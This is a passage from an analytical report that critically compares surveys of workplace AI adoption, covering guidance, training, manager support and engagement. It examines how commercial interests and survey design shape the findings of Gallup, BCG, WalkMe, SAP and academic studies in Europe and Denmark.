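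Enthusiastic employees may also judge their managers more kindly. Seniority complicates the comparison too. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* shows that 51% of leaders used AI frequently in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 26% of employees who manage nobody. The group with all three conditions therefore probably includes many senior people, whose jobs differ from others' in pay, freedom and many other ways.

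Within organisations that have adopted AI, Gallup found a gap of eight points between employees who use AI at least weekly and those who use it less. Gallup is less careful about this gap than about the six-point gap between organisations with and without AI, writing that AI use is "more clearly the operating factor" here. But people in the same organisation also differ in rank, type of work and enthusiasm, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between organisations.

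In a stricter test of a related link, Makridis, who is affiliated with Gallup, found that frequent AI users were clearly more engaged than people who rarely or never used AI if they had heard of a clear plan, but about equally engaged if neither group had. The gap in engagement was 0.213 standard deviations larger among employees who had heard of a plan. If scores follow a bell curve, a rise of that size would move an employee from the middle of the ranking to above about 58% of colleagues.

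That comparison is between different people. Makridis then used repeated surveys to compare each person only with themselves at other times, which removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as ambition or a cheerful temperament. The link shrank by about 70%, from 0.213 to 0.064. The remaining link is enough to move an employee from the middle to above about 53% of colleagues. Some of the shrinkage may be due to careless answers, which matter more when the analysis depends on people who changed their answers. What remains could reflect something else that changed at the same time, such as getting a better boss, and Makridis does not claim to have proved a cause.

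The same study has some evidence in favour of plans. Among people who changed employers, frequent AI use without a clear plan was associated with burnout 0.272 standard deviations higher, and a plan offset most of the difference. This is a more demanding test, because a new job brings new managers and policies. But it uses fewer than 4,000 survey responses, and people who move to an employer with a clear plan may have picked one that is better run in other ways too.

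Makridis also found that employees who had recently received meaningful feedback were more likely to say their organisation had a clear plan. This suggests people judge whether there is a plan partly by how their managers treat them day to day. If so, an employer that only published a plan might see little of the 15-point difference.

Results from August give another reason for caution. Overall engagement fell to 29%, the lowest level since 2011. Since the previous quarter, the engagement advantage associated with AI adoption had shrunk from five points to two among remote staff and from eight points to two among hybrid staff. It stayed at four to five points among people who work on site. In July, Gallup suggested that rising manager support might help explain why more employees knew what was expected of them. By August, the share of employees who knew had dropped from 49% to 46%, below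 its 2025 level. The latest published figure for manager support is from May, so outsiders can't check whether support also fell.

### Productivity ratings

Employees whose managers actively support AI use tend to have better opinions of it. In the July report, 33% of these employees gave AI a strong rating for productivity, compared with 9% of other employees. These figures seem to count only those who chose the best possible rating. In organisations that have adopted AI, 36% of employees have strong manager support, so the weighted average of the two figures is about 18%. That is close to the 17% of employees in those organisations who called AI's effect on their productivity "extremely positive".

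The same sum points to a probable mistake in Gallup's report. Gallup gives 17% as the figure for people who use AI at least weekly, but a few lines later it gives 24% for that group. The 17% almost certainly belongs to all employees in AI-adopting organisations. Among frequent users who were engaged and had a plan and manager support, 50% gave the top rating. Gallup uses the 17% to describe them as nearly three times as likely to do so as frequent users overall. Using the 24% instead, they are about twice as likely.

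Even a twofold difference is hard to interpret. Gallup picked this group partly for being engaged, and people who are enthusiastic about their work may rate most parts of it more highly, including the software. A clerk with a supportive manager may feel more positive about the work without matching invoices any faster. Managers may also give the most support where AI works best, in which case the AI's success explains the support.

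### Gallup's business in management advice

Gallup sells advice on managing people and says more than 4,000 organisations use its workplace platform. It ends its page on AI and productivity by offering help with management practices. Gallup therefore benefits commercially from the message that managers matter most, much as SAP benefits from the message that jobs need redesigning.

HR Reporter's *Half of CHROs not confident managers can guide AI use by workers* describes a Gallup survey of 102 heads of HR, half of whom had little or no confidence in their managers' ability to guide employees on AI. With so few respondents, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points even in a random sample.

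Gallup's interest is a bigger problem for its interpretations than for its counts. It has little to gain from reporting that 53% of employees use AI rather than 60%, and it explains how it arrived at the figure. But it also calls manager support the "strongest driver" of AI adoption, which implies a cause, while the data show an association. Gallup's advice also changes less than its results. In July, when engagement was flat, it told employers to equip their managers to coach staff on AI. In October, after engagement had fallen, Harter (2026), in *U.S. Employee Engagement Below 30% for First Time in 15 Years*, presented the decline as a sign of how important communication and manager support are when employers introduce AI.

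## The BCG and WalkMe surveys

Boston Consulting Group (BCG), an American management consultancy, has surveyed workers about AI every year since 2023. For *AI at Work* (2026), BCG questioned 11,749 people in 14 markets, some of which are groups of countries, such as the Nordics. The sample is split almost equally between leaders, managers and what BCG calls frontline employees. The smallest companies listed have revenue of $100 million.

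BCG uses "frontline" to mean white-collar employees without managerial duties, although the word usually suggests nurses, shop assistants or factory workers. Its definition would include the invoice clerk but not the people loading the firm's lorries.

BCG X, the consultancy's technology unit, ran the survey, according to BCG's Japanese press release *72％が AI によって仕事に求められるスキルが変わったと回答* (2026). BCG does not say how it found respondents, when it questioned them or how it worded the questions.

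BCG reports that 74% of frontline employees, and 62% of those in the United States, use AI regularly, meaning at least several times a week. Gallup found that only 26% of American employees who don't manage anyone used AI that often in the second quarter of 2026. Gallup's survey includes drivers and cooks, while BCG's doesn't, which probably explains much of the difference.

The 74% is also 23 points higher than a year earlier, after no growth between 2024 and 2025. BCG (2026) attributes the increase mainly to older workers, people in operational roles and slower markets catching up. A change in how BCG recruited survey participants could also have contributed.

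### Guidance on time saved

Among frontline employees who use AI regularly, 42% say it saves them at least eight hours a week, and 66% say their organisation gives limited or no guidance on what to do with the time saved. The 66% is a share of all regular users, including any who save only a few minutes. If 74% of frontline employees use AI regularly, about 49% of all frontline employees are regular users who report limited or no guidance (66% of 74%), and about 31% report saving at least eight hours a week (42% of 74%).

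Several accounts of the survey report these figures inaccurately. In the Fortune article *AI productivity gains are real but so is bad management*, Rogelberg (2026) describes all of the nearly 12,000 respondents as frontline employees, though only 4,040 were. *AI saves workers a day a week* (2026), from the technology news site CIO.com, reports that 66% "are not given guidance", but the figure covers people who get limited guidance as well as those who get none. BCG has not published the number in each group. The 66% may include people who have had some guidance, such as a clerk whose manager once suggested spending spare time on late deliveries.

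This kind of guidance is much narrower than that in SAP's survey. SAP asked who had started the changes in people's jobs, and BCG asked what happens to the hours left over. The wholesale firm could plan the clerk's new job in detail, train the clerk and set clear rules, but the clerk would still be in BCG's 66% if nobody had mentioned the free hours.

BCG's results depend on the kind of guidance it asked about. Among regular AI users who had heard of AI agents, 54% of frontline employees said their company had no clear guidance on managing teams of people and AI. In the whole sample, 36% felt properly trained, the same share as in 2025.

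David Martin, who leads BCG's work on people and organisation, told CIO.com that employees could be directed to spend saved time on customer service, quality improvement, innovation or faster execution. Without such direction, he argued, the value "can simply leak out of the organization". BCG supports this with the finding that 58% of frontline employees who regularly use AI do not put the time into more strategic work. But a firm may want its clerk to use the time to call suppliers about late deliveries, which is not strategic work. The figure also does not show how many employees spend the time on nothing useful.

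Managers are no better off than the people they manage, with 66% also reporting limited or no guidance on saved time, compared with 52% of leaders. The 61% average for all regular users in the sample is low partly because leaders make up about a third of BCG's respondents. In a workforce of 80% frontline employees, 15% managers and 5% leaders, the same answers would average about 65%.

### Does a clear strategy matter more than tools?

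BCG's main message to chief executives is that strategy matters more than tools. It announced that a clear strategy "lifts measurable business impact by 25 percentage points", while better tools alone add about five. BCG got these figures by sorting regular AI users into four groups and counting how many in each reported a measurable impact, which it defines as an improvement in key business metrics attributed to AI.

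| | Limited access to tools | Strong access to tools |
|---|---|---|
| Limited strategic clarity | 55% | 60% |
| Strong strategic clarity | 80% | 83% |

The 25 points are the difference between 55% and 80% of people reporting an impact, and the five points are the difference between 55% and 60%. They don't measure the size of the impact, and BCG does not describe checking the answers against company accounts. BCG's *Strategic Clarity Drives AI Value* (2026), a letter from its chief executive, presents a similar comparison between 80% and 60% as a 20-point lift in "measurable business output", which wrongly implies that BCG measured what companies produce.

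Employees' rank could explain part of the gap. BCG notes that managers and leaders find guidance clearer than frontline employees do and also perceive more impact. Suppose 90% of leaders and 50% of frontline employees report an impact, regardless of how clear the strategy is. If leaders make up three-quarters of the group with a clear strategy and one-eighth of the group without one, 80% of the first group and 55% of the second will report an impact. This reproduces BCG's 25-point gap even though strategy has no effect in the example. The real groups are probably less lopsided, so rank is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but BCG does not report adjusting for it.

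The doubts about Gallup's figures for manager support apply here too. Companies where AI works well may talk about their strategy more, and satisfied employees may rate both strategy and results highly.

The comparison with tools is unfair for two further reasons. First, everyone in the table uses AI at least several times a week, so even those with "limited access" have some AI to use, and the table can't show how much a company gains by giving tools to people who have none. Second, BCG defined strong clarity on strategy more strictly than strong access to tools. An organisation has strong clarity only if it makes AI a priority, has a clear AI strategy and has guidelines for time saved, whereas offering either the tools or a chance to test and experiment with them counts as strong access. A stricter definition tends to pick out unusually well-run companies, which would widen the gap for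 strategy.

A weaker version of BCG's claim, that giving people software without telling them what it is for may achieve little, is still plausible. Rogelberg recounts that Amazon scrapped its internal tracking of AI use after employees, according to the Financial Times, set AI bots to useless tasks. Those employees apparently had no good reason to use AI beyond meeting a target.

### WalkMe on training

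WalkMe, which SAP owns, sells software that runs on top of a company's other programs and shows users what to do next. For example, the clerk might see a box beside the payment field explaining when a second person has to approve an invoice. WalkMe therefore has a direct interest in showing that workers lack guidance.

In July 2025 the polling company Propeller Insights surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at work. WalkMe, which commissioned the survey, reported that 7.5% had received extensive training and 23% had received none (WalkMe, 2025). The remaining respondents, roughly 70%, had some training but did not consider it extensive. The 23% is the better measure of a training shortage, because someone who only uses a chatbot to tidy up emails may not need extensive training.

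WalkMe balanced the sample by age, gender, industry, company size and seniority. It reports a margin of error of 3 points but does not describe the sample as random.

The 23% is close to an earlier result from BCG. In BCG's 2025 survey, 18% of regular AI users had received no training, according to the HR news site UNLEASH (2025).

Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘AI shame’ is running rampant in the corporate sector*, reports that 3.7% of entry-level employees had received substantial training, compared with 17.1% of top executives. The article describes Gen Z workers as unsupported, yet only 13.5% of them had received no training, compared with 23% of all respondents.

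WalkMe also found that 51% of respondents had received conflicting guidance on when and how to use AI. SAP published this on its own news site as evidence that employees are largely left to find their own way, but these respondents did receive guidance. A clerk, for example, may have one memo that encourages AI and another that forbids putting supplier data into it. That clerk's firm needs to settle on one rule, and more guidance could make matters worse.

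For WalkMe's *The State of Digital Adoption 2026* (2026), an outside agency surveyed 3,750 people in 14 countries online in the first quarter of 2026. All worked for organisations with at least 1,000 employees; 2,050 were office and hybrid workers, and 1,700 were senior leaders responsible for technology. Among the workers, 38% felt well trained on the software and AI tools they were expected to use, and 46% received guidance while doing their work. About a third did not know which AI tools their employer allowed.

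In June 2026 Propeller Insights surveyed another 2,037 American AI users. WalkMe's *The AI Confidence Trap* (2026) reports that 90% felt confident using AI, but only 24.6% said it worked on the first try. When asked what would help most, 33.7% chose better integration between AI and their everyday programs, and 30.2% chose guidance built into those programs. Fewer chose separate training courses. WalkMe concludes that more training in the basics will not improve results. In *Workers are lying less about AI*, Lichtenberg (2026) points out that WalkMe sells a product to close the gap its data describes.

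WalkMe's own larger survey partly contradicts that conclusion. In it, 34% of workers said the biggest factor in getting up to speed was training before they had to use a tool, while 31% said it was ease of use and a natural fit with their work. The questions differ, so both results could be right, but together they don't support giving up on training.

### The gap between executives and workers

WalkMe's *Enterprises Lose 51 Workdays Per Employee to Technology Friction Annually* (2026), the press release for the 2026 survey, states that 61% of executives trust AI for complex, business-critical decisions, compared with 9% of workers. In the full report, however, the 61% is for "complex work" and the 9% is for "high-impact work". These are different things, since a difficult spreadsheet can be complex without much depending on it. If respondents saw those different words, some of the 52-point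 gap comes from the wording of the questions.

Another 55% of workers trust AI only for simple, non-critical tasks. If this and the 9% are answers to the same question, the remaining 36% gave answers that WalkMe has not published. Some of them may trust AI with fairly demanding work. The executives in the sample also decide what technology their companies buy, which gives them reasons to believe in the tools they chose.

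A second gap, about whether employees have adequate tools, is less reliable. WalkMe compares the 88% of leaders who believe employees have them with the 21% of workers who *fully* agree. The 21% excludes workers who mostly agree, and the press release omits the word "fully". WalkMe also warns in its notes that, for one of the seven topics it compares, the two groups' figures run in opposite directions and readers should not compare that gap with the others.

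Executives probably have a rosier view than their staff, since a gap as large as 61% to 9% is unlikely to come from wording alone, but the exact size of the gap means little.

### How much the agreement is worth

BCG, WalkMe and SAP all report that many employees lack guidance on AI. None has published its full questionnaire, but their descriptions of the results show that they asked about different things.

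| Survey | Subject of the question | Answer counted | Base | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCG, 2026 | What to do with time saved by AI | Limited or no guidance | Frontline regular AI users | 66% |
| WalkMe, 2025 | Training in AI | None | American AI users | 23% |
| WalkMe, 2025 | When and how to use AI | Guidance conflicts | American AI users | 51% |
| WalkMe, 2026 | Guidance while working | Receives it | Office and hybrid workers | 46% |
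| SAP, 2026 | Who started changes in the job | The employee alone, or they just happened | Employees and managers, possibly only some of them | 51% |

One 51% figure refers to people whose employers sent mixed messages, and the other refers to changes that nobody directed. An employee could be in both groups or in neither. Neither survey confirms the other's percentages or Gallup's finding that 26% of American employees have heard of a clear AI plan.

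The SAP and WalkMe surveys are not independent of each other, because SAP owns WalkMe. A company that chooses its own survey questions can nearly always find something that employees lack, and BCG, WalkMe and SAP each found a shortage of something they sell or are developing. BCG advises on strategy, WalkMe puts guidance inside software, and SAP is developing a method for redesigning jobs.

Such agreement can add little evidence. Suppose a seller would report a shortage 90% of the time if there was one and 80% of the time if there wasn't. A reader who starts out 50% sure of a shortage should be about 53% sure after one such survey and 59% sure after three, even if the three were independent. Now suppose a research body with nothing to sell would also report a real shortage 90% of the time, but would report a nonexistent one only 20% of the time. One survey from that body should make the same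 reader about 82% sure.

The companies' results are more useful where the companies have less to gain from them. BCG and WalkMe both found that guidance was scarcer among junior staff than among executives, and Gallup found that leaders were much less likely than other employees to be unsure whether their organisation had adopted AI. None of the companies needs this difference between ranks to exist. Comparing ranks within one survey also avoids some of the doubts about how keen its respondents are on AI. BCG's result for managers suggests that employers who rely on managers to tell staff how to use saved time may first have to give the managers that guidance.

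## Who starts AI use in European workplaces

In about a third of cases in SAP's 2026 survey, employees had changed their own jobs without guidance. They may have started using AI themselves, or their employers may have introduced it and left them to adapt on their own. Three recent studies by university and government researchers, who don't sell software or management advice, help distinguish between these two possibilities.

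*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) has the widest coverage. Golo Henseke, a labour researcher at University College London, analysed the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, which interviewed about 36,600 workers face to face in 35 countries. Eurofound, the EU agency behind the survey, drew a probability sample, and most interviews took place in the first half of 2024. In-person interviews can reach cleaners and lorry drivers who would not join an online panel.

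Of these workers, 12% used generative AI for their job. The share ranged from under 3% in Bosnia-Herzegovina to about 25% in Luxembourg. Workers could answer only yes or no to the question about ChatGPT and similar tools, so the answers don't show how often they used them.

The 12% figure is now badly out of date. The European Central Bank (ECB) surveys about 20,000 people a month in 11 euro area countries, and Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) reports that the share of workers using AI there doubled in two years. A later ECB analysis counts only workers who use AI at least weekly (Business Quarter, *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%*, 2026). Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed six European countries and the United States (*Mind the Gap*, 2026). The newest American figure is 45%, from the GenAI Adoption Tracker (Bick, Blandin and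 Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, 2026).

| Place | Date | What the survey counted | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 European countries | 2024 | Generative AI | 12% |
| Euro area | 2024 | AI | 26% |
| Euro area | 2026 | AI | 52% |
| Euro area | August 2026 | AI, at least weekly | 44% |
| Six European countries | January–February 2026 | Generative AI | 32% |
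| United States | January–February 2026 | Generative AI | 43% |
| United States | Second quarter of 2026 | Generative AI | 45% |

For 2024, the ECB's figure is more than twice Henseke's. The ECB probably counts more kinds of AI, and its survey leaves out countries such as Romania and Bosnia-Herzegovina, where few people used AI. This makes levels of use hard to compare across surveys, but use grew in every survey that repeated its questions.

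### Which workers take up AI

Researchers call an occupation "exposed" to AI if AI could do many of its tasks or speed them up. Exposure doesn't show whether anyone in the occupation uses AI or whether the job is at risk.

Henseke measured exposure with an index built from a large international survey of adults' skills. AI models rated whether a language model could substantially cut the time each task in the survey takes. An occupation's score is the share of its workers whose jobs fall in the most exposed fifth of all jobs. IT professionals score highest, followed by legal, social and cultural professionals. Refuse workers and kitchen assistants score lowest.

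Exposure predicted use well. About 25% of the most exposed fifth of the workforce used AI, compared with 1.5% of the least exposed fifth. Still, about three in four people in the most suitable occupations did not use it. Exposure does "not definitively predict adoption" in the United States either, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, a summary of research by some of the economists behind *Mind the Gap*.

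Henseke then compared employees within the same occupation to see who was likelier to turn exposure into use. Three characteristics stood out when the analysis considered everything together:

- a degree or other higher education;
- abstract tasks, such as solving unforeseen problems and making difficult decisions;
- a say in workplace decisions, meaning that the employer consults employees on objectives, involves them in improving how work is done and lets them apply their own ideas.

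The differences were modest. For each standard deviation increase on the exposure scale, the chance of using AI rose 2.7 percentage points more for graduates than for other employees, and 1.6 points more for employees whose say in decisions was one standard deviation greater.

Having a say in decisions is different from having freedom over one's own tasks. The invoice clerk at the wholesale firm may be free to process invoices in any order and at any speed, but this kind of freedom no longer made a clear difference once Henseke had accounted for the other characteristics. It did matter whether the firm asked the clerk how it should handle invoices.

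This result fits more than one account of who starts AI use. A clerk with a say might start using a chatbot alone, confident that nobody will object, or might help the firm choose an invoice-matching agent, which it then buys for everyone. The survey had no question about who had introduced the AI. Workers' reports of AI use closely matched firms' own reports across 303 combinations of industry and country, with a correlation of 0.86 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Henseke acknowledges that the data cannot show whether firms' investment leads workers to use AI or the reverse.

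Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a firm may start consulting a clerk who has become its expert on AI.

### Testing whether AI changed people's tasks

In the same survey, 24% of workers said technology had removed some of their tasks, and 34% said it had created new ones. Among people who used a computer at work, AI users were 13 percentage points more likely than similar non-users to report removed tasks and 10 points more likely to report new ones.

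These gaps may have little to do with AI, because the question was about technology in general. For example, a clerk who starts using a chatbot in the year the firm replaces its accounting system would count as an AI user whose tasks had changed, even if the new accounting system caused the whole change.

Henseke used a shift-share design to separate AI's effect from other changes. In a hypothetical example, AI is common in country A and rare in country B, and the following shares of workers report new tasks.

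| | Professionals | Sales staff | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (AI common) | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Country B (AI rare) | 45% | 25% | 20 points |

Both occupations have more new tasks in country A, but anything that affects the whole country, such as a boom in online shopping, could cause that. Professionals have more new tasks than sales staff in both countries, which could be due to the nature of professional work. AI suits professionals' tasks better and people in country A use more of it, so if AI creates tasks, the gap between the occupations should be wider in country A. In this example, the gap is 20 points in both countries, which gives no sign that AI creates tasks.

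Henseke predicted AI use for 344 groups of computer users, each made up of one broad type of occupation in one country. The prediction is the occupation's exposure (the "share") multiplied by how common AI is among other workers in the country (the "shift"). Henseke then checked whether groups with higher predicted use reported more changes in their tasks.

The table shows how the link shrank as Henseke accounted for other explanations. Each figure is the difference in the share of workers reporting a change when AI use in a group is 10 points higher.

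| | New tasks | Removed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | +6.5 points | +1.9 points |
| Allowing for occupation | +4.0 points | +0.3 points |
| Allowing for occupation and country | +2.1 points | +0.3 points |
| Shift-share design | +1.0 point | −2.5 points |

Neither figure in the last row is distinguishable from zero. Henseke concludes that early AI use had no detectable effect on the tasks workers reported. One possible reason is that people in jobs that were already changing were more likely to take up AI. Another is that workers were fitting AI into their existing tasks.

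The result is stronger for removed tasks than for new ones. For new tasks, the published standard errors give a 95% range of about −2.2 to +4.2 points. If AI had caused the whole 10-point gap between users and non-users, a 10-point rise in AI use would add 1.0 point, which is what the shift-share design found. The test was too imprecise to distinguish this from no effect, so AI may well have created new tasks for one user in ten. For removed tasks, the 95% range is about −5.1 to +0.1 points. If AI had caused the whole 13-point gap, the figure would be +1.3, well outside that range.

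These results assume that nothing else, such as remote work, was changing exposed occupations especially fast in the countries where AI was common. When Henseke allowed for remote work, AI still had no detectable effect, but the design became worse at predicting AI use, a sign that it partly picks up digital technology in general. Henseke points out that this would probably make AI's effect look larger than it is, so the null result is stronger evidence. Using firms' reports of AI use instead of workers' reports gave similar results.

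The survey also could not pick up every kind of change, such as people doing the same tasks faster. Henseke cites an experiment in which Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software, cut the time people spent on email without changing the number or mix of their tasks.

By contrast, 88% of SAP's respondents attributed changes in their work at least partly to their own use of AI. They were describing a later period, when AI was more capable and more widely used. SAP also asked whether people did more or less of each kind of work, so it would have counted changes that Eurofound's question missed. Henseke's null result from 2024 therefore can't refute the 88%, but it does give a reason to doubt people's explanations of their own changes. AI users in 2024 also reported more change than other workers, and much of that difference disappeared after adjusting for occupation and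 country.

### The case for employers

Bick and colleagues attribute the larger role in starting AI use to employers. They surveyed workers online in the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands, with about 5,000 respondents per country in mid-2025 and 3,000 in early 2026. They recruited respondents from a commercial panel rather than a probability sample, but weighted the answers to match each country's workforce. Earlier American surveys with the same design produced results close to official statistics on hours, earnings and industries.

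Across both rounds, AI use among employees was on average 10.9 points lower in the European countries than in the United States. The researchers estimated that this gap would shrink by 6.1 points, a little over half, if Europe had the American mix of ages, education, occupations, industries and firm sizes. The mix accounted for the whole gap in Sweden and none of it in the United Kingdom.

They then added whether each worker's employer encouraged AI use, and nearly all of the gap disappeared. Encouragement alone accounted for 80% of the gap. The 80% and the earlier "little over half" come from separate calculations and overlap, because some of what first looked like the effect of industry or firm size was associated with encouragement.

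Among workers whose employer provided neither AI tools nor training, 47% used AI if the employer encouraged it and 10% if it did not. Among those who had tools but no encouragement or training, 21% used AI. Training made no difference once the researchers accounted for encouragement and tools. In the United States, 42% of employees had both encouragement and tools, compared with 16% in Italy, where 70% had no encouragement, tools or training.

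The researchers also found that AI use was higher in firms that reward good performance. This link vanished once they accounted for encouragement, tools and training, so these firms seem to have more AI users because they promote AI, rather than because ambitious employees look for better tools themselves.

Bick and colleagues say their evidence is correlational. Workers reported the encouragement themselves, and a clerk who already uses a chatbot is more likely to remember a director's email praising AI than a colleague who deleted it. Encouragement may also follow use. A clerk who shows a manager a good reminder letter drafted with a chatbot and hears "keep going" can truthfully report encouragement, despite having started without it. Both effects would make encouragement seem to increase AI use more than it does.

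The gap is also uncertain. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Використання штучного інтелекту європейськими працівниками не меньше ніж в США* (Сизов, 2026), the ECB described weekly AI use in the euro area in August 2026 as comparable with American rates. Europe is unlikely to have caught up quickly, since Bick and colleagues found growth of only about one point or less in Germany, France and Italy between their two rounds. A more plausible explanation is that the surveys differ in what they count as AI. If the gap is much smaller than 10.9 points, explaining 80% of it matters less, although the contrast between 47% and 10% would remain.

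### The case for employees

In Germany, most people who use AI at work chose their main tool themselves. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of employees from official records by web and telephone between July and December 2024. About 9,800 took part, roughly one in ten of those selected. The researchers linked the answers to records of the employees' workplaces and weighted them to match the German workforce by age, skill and firm size.

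In SAP's 2026 survey, 64% of employees used AI, more than five times Henseke's European figure for the same year. SAP defined AI use much more broadly than Henseke did. It included translation programs, voice assistants and robots that work beside people, and counted even those who used such tools "rarely" as users. Only 20% used AI often or always.

The researchers also asked users to name their most important AI tool and say whether their employer had formally introduced it. Only about a third said it had. The researchers call the rest informal users and conclude that AI is spreading mainly from the bottom up. ZEW's *Employees Use AI*, a summary by one of the research institutes involved, presents this as firms falling behind what their employees want.

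Employers look more important among frequent users. Among formal users, whose employer had introduced their main tool, 45% used AI often or always, compared with 23% of informal users. Formal users were about 21% of all employees and informal users about 43%, so each group made up about half of the 20% of employees who used AI frequently.

Bick and colleagues cite this German survey to support their argument, saying that workers are almost twice as likely to use AI programs that their firm has formally introduced. They appear to have misread it. The German figures compare how often existing users work with AI, and don't measure whether formal introduction turns non-users into users. Arntz and colleagues conclude that formal introduction does not widen access, because formal and informal users have similar education and similarly complex jobs.

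Formal users also reported larger gains in speed, quality and quantity of work, by a little under half a point on a scale from 0 to 4. This difference persisted among people in the same workplace. Formal users were about 8 percentage points more likely to have had some training in the past year, but this difference faded in comparisons within workplaces. Firms that introduce AI seem to train more people in general, including those who picked their own tools.

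"Informal" use means that the employer didn't introduce the tool, but users may still have had guidance. A clerk might use a free chatbot that the firm never introduced, yet follow the firm's written rules and discuss the results with a manager every week. Nor does an official tool guarantee that employees will get guidance or use it. In *Beyond Training*, Sahni and Chilton (2025) interviewed ten experienced professionals who used Microsoft's Copilot at work. Nine said that formal training would be useful, yet seven had ignored the introductory videos they were given, and eight learned by trial and error. Because the sample was small and recruited through professional networks, these figures illustrate the behaviour but don't show how common it is.

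### How both accounts can be true

Henseke sides with the German researchers, saying that the importance of skills and a say in decisions is consistent with worker-led adoption. But the two accounts are about different questions, since Bick and colleagues mainly explain why some countries have more AI users than others, while Arntz and colleagues describe where users in one country got their tools.

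In a hypothetical example, two countries have 100 workers each, and 20 in each start using AI on their own. Employers persuade another 20 workers in the first country but only 5 in the second. Employer encouragement then explains the entire gap between 40 users and 25, even though four out of five users in the second country started by themselves.

The same worker can count as evidence for both explanations. Nearly half of the workers whose employer encouraged AI use but provided no tools or training were using AI, presumably through free or personal accounts. Bick and colleagues would see the employer's influence in this use. In the German survey, these workers would probably say that their employer had not introduced their main tool, so they would count as informal users.

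Timing may also matter, because the German interviews took place in 2024, when many firms had not yet decided what to do about AI. Some may have introduced official tools since. Surveying users on when they first tried AI and when their employer first encouraged it would show which usually comes first.

### What this means for SAP's third

In SAP's 2026 survey, 32% of cases were self-directed. That is lower than expected if employees mostly start AI use themselves, given that about two-thirds of German users had found their own main tool. Employers may have become more involved by 2026. Many people who choose their own tool may also still agree with a manager on how it should change their job. If employees do mostly start AI use themselves, an employer that wants to give guidance first has to find out what its staff already use.

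If most people start using AI because their employers encourage it, few of the employees in SAP's 32% would have been entirely on their own. In Bick and colleagues' figures for the United States, 44% of employees had no encouragement, tools or training. If about 10% of them used AI, they made up only a tenth of all American users. If SAP's respondents were similar, people without that support could account for at most roughly a third of the self-directed changes. The rest would have come from employees whose employers had promoted or supplied AI but given no guidance on how the job should change. That would fit Fortune's headline about bosses pressing ahead better than anything SAP has published does.

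For Italy, the same calculation gives about a quarter of users, enough to account for most of SAP's 32%. The weight of each explanation therefore depends heavily on where SAP's respondents work, which SAP has not disclosed.

Henseke's finding about workplace decisions suggests that some self-directed changes may be a sign of trust. An employer that regularly asks a clerk how to improve invoice handling may be happy for the clerk to try an AI agent and reorganise the morning's work around it. Some researchers argue that such changes can benefit employees. SAP's 32% would include both this clerk and one who had asked for help and received none.

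## What employer support changed in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), economists Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago and Emilie Vestergaard of the University of Copenhagen compared Danish workers whose employers supported the use of AI chatbots with similar workers whose employers did nothing. They linked workers' survey answers to official records of pay and hours, so their findings on earnings don't depend on workers' memory.

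Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 people through the digital mailbox that every Dane has. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces completed the main survey in November and December 2024. All worked in one of 11 occupations with tasks that chatbots can speed up: accountants, customer support staff, financial advisers, HR staff, IT support staff, journalists, lawyers and other legal staff, marketing staff, office clerks, software developers and teachers. These occupations account for about a fifth of the hours worked in Denmark. The invoice clerk would count as an office clerk, but the results don't extend to the people who load the firm's lorries.

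About 22% of those invited gave complete answers. To test whether keen AI users were more likely to reply, the researchers offered randomly chosen people a chance at a bigger prize. Groups offered bigger prizes replied more often, and their chatbot use was at most two points lower. This result is reassuring, but the test is weak because even the biggest prize raised the response rate only from 20% to 23%.

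### What employers did

The researchers asked whether employers encouraged staff to use chatbots, provided a company chatbot or offered training. A company chatbot is usually a version of ChatGPT that the firm has adapted to its own data and security rules.

About 43% of workers said their employer encouraged chatbot use, 21% said it was allowed, and 6% said it was forbidden. The rest reported no policy or didn't know. An earlier version of the research, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), reported that 38% had a company chatbot and 30% had taken a course, usually one their employer had arranged.

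Encouragement often came with other support. Of the workers whose employers encouraged them, 61% had a company chatbot, 39% had training and 29% had both. Another 29% had only encouragement, which could be as little as one email from a director. The three initiatives don't include two kinds of guidance, a plan for the job and instructions on using the time saved.

### Who used chatbots

Chatbot use was far more common where employers had taken initiatives. The table compares workers in the same occupations and of similar age, gender and experience. Some figures are sums of the researchers' separate estimates, so they may be off by a point.

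| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Company chatbot only | 57% |
| Training only | 69% |
| Encouragement only | 76% |
| Encouragement and company chatbot | 78% |
| Encouragement and training | 89% |
| All three | 93% |

The 41% fits the German finding that most users chose their main AI tool themselves. But these figures include anyone who had tried a chatbot at work even once. Daily use was much rarer, at 7% with no employer initiative, 18% with encouragement alone and 28% with all three.

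Where employers encouraged chatbots, providing a company chatbot made little difference to how many employees had tried one, probably because free versions were easily available. Training was still linked to more employees having tried one, although Bick and colleagues found no separate link with training in Europe and the United States. Part of the Danish link may exist because people try a chatbot during the course, or because those who already use one sign up.

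Employer encouragement was also associated with a smaller gap in chatbot use between men and women. In the 2025 version, women were about 12 percentage points less likely than comparable men to have used a chatbot where employers did not encourage it, and 5 points less likely where they did. Where employers banned chatbots, use was about a third of its usual level.

As with Gallup's link between manager support and engagement, employer support may not have caused these differences. The researchers found that a firm's age, size, productivity and ownership explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations, so similar firms had made different choices. The results also held when they used colleagues' reports of what the employer did, which makes it less likely that enthusiastic users just remembered more encouragement. But the researchers could not measure some differences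 between employers, such as how good the managers were.

### What users gained

Users with encouragement reported more benefits than users without any employer support, but users who had only training reported slightly fewer.

| Benefit reported by users | No initiative | Training only | Encouragement only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves some time | 70% | 64% | 79% | 82% |
| Saves over an hour per day of use | 15% | 14% | 18% | 19% |
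| Better quality of work | 46% | 42% | 54% | 62% |
| More creativity | 45% | 42% | 51% | 56% |

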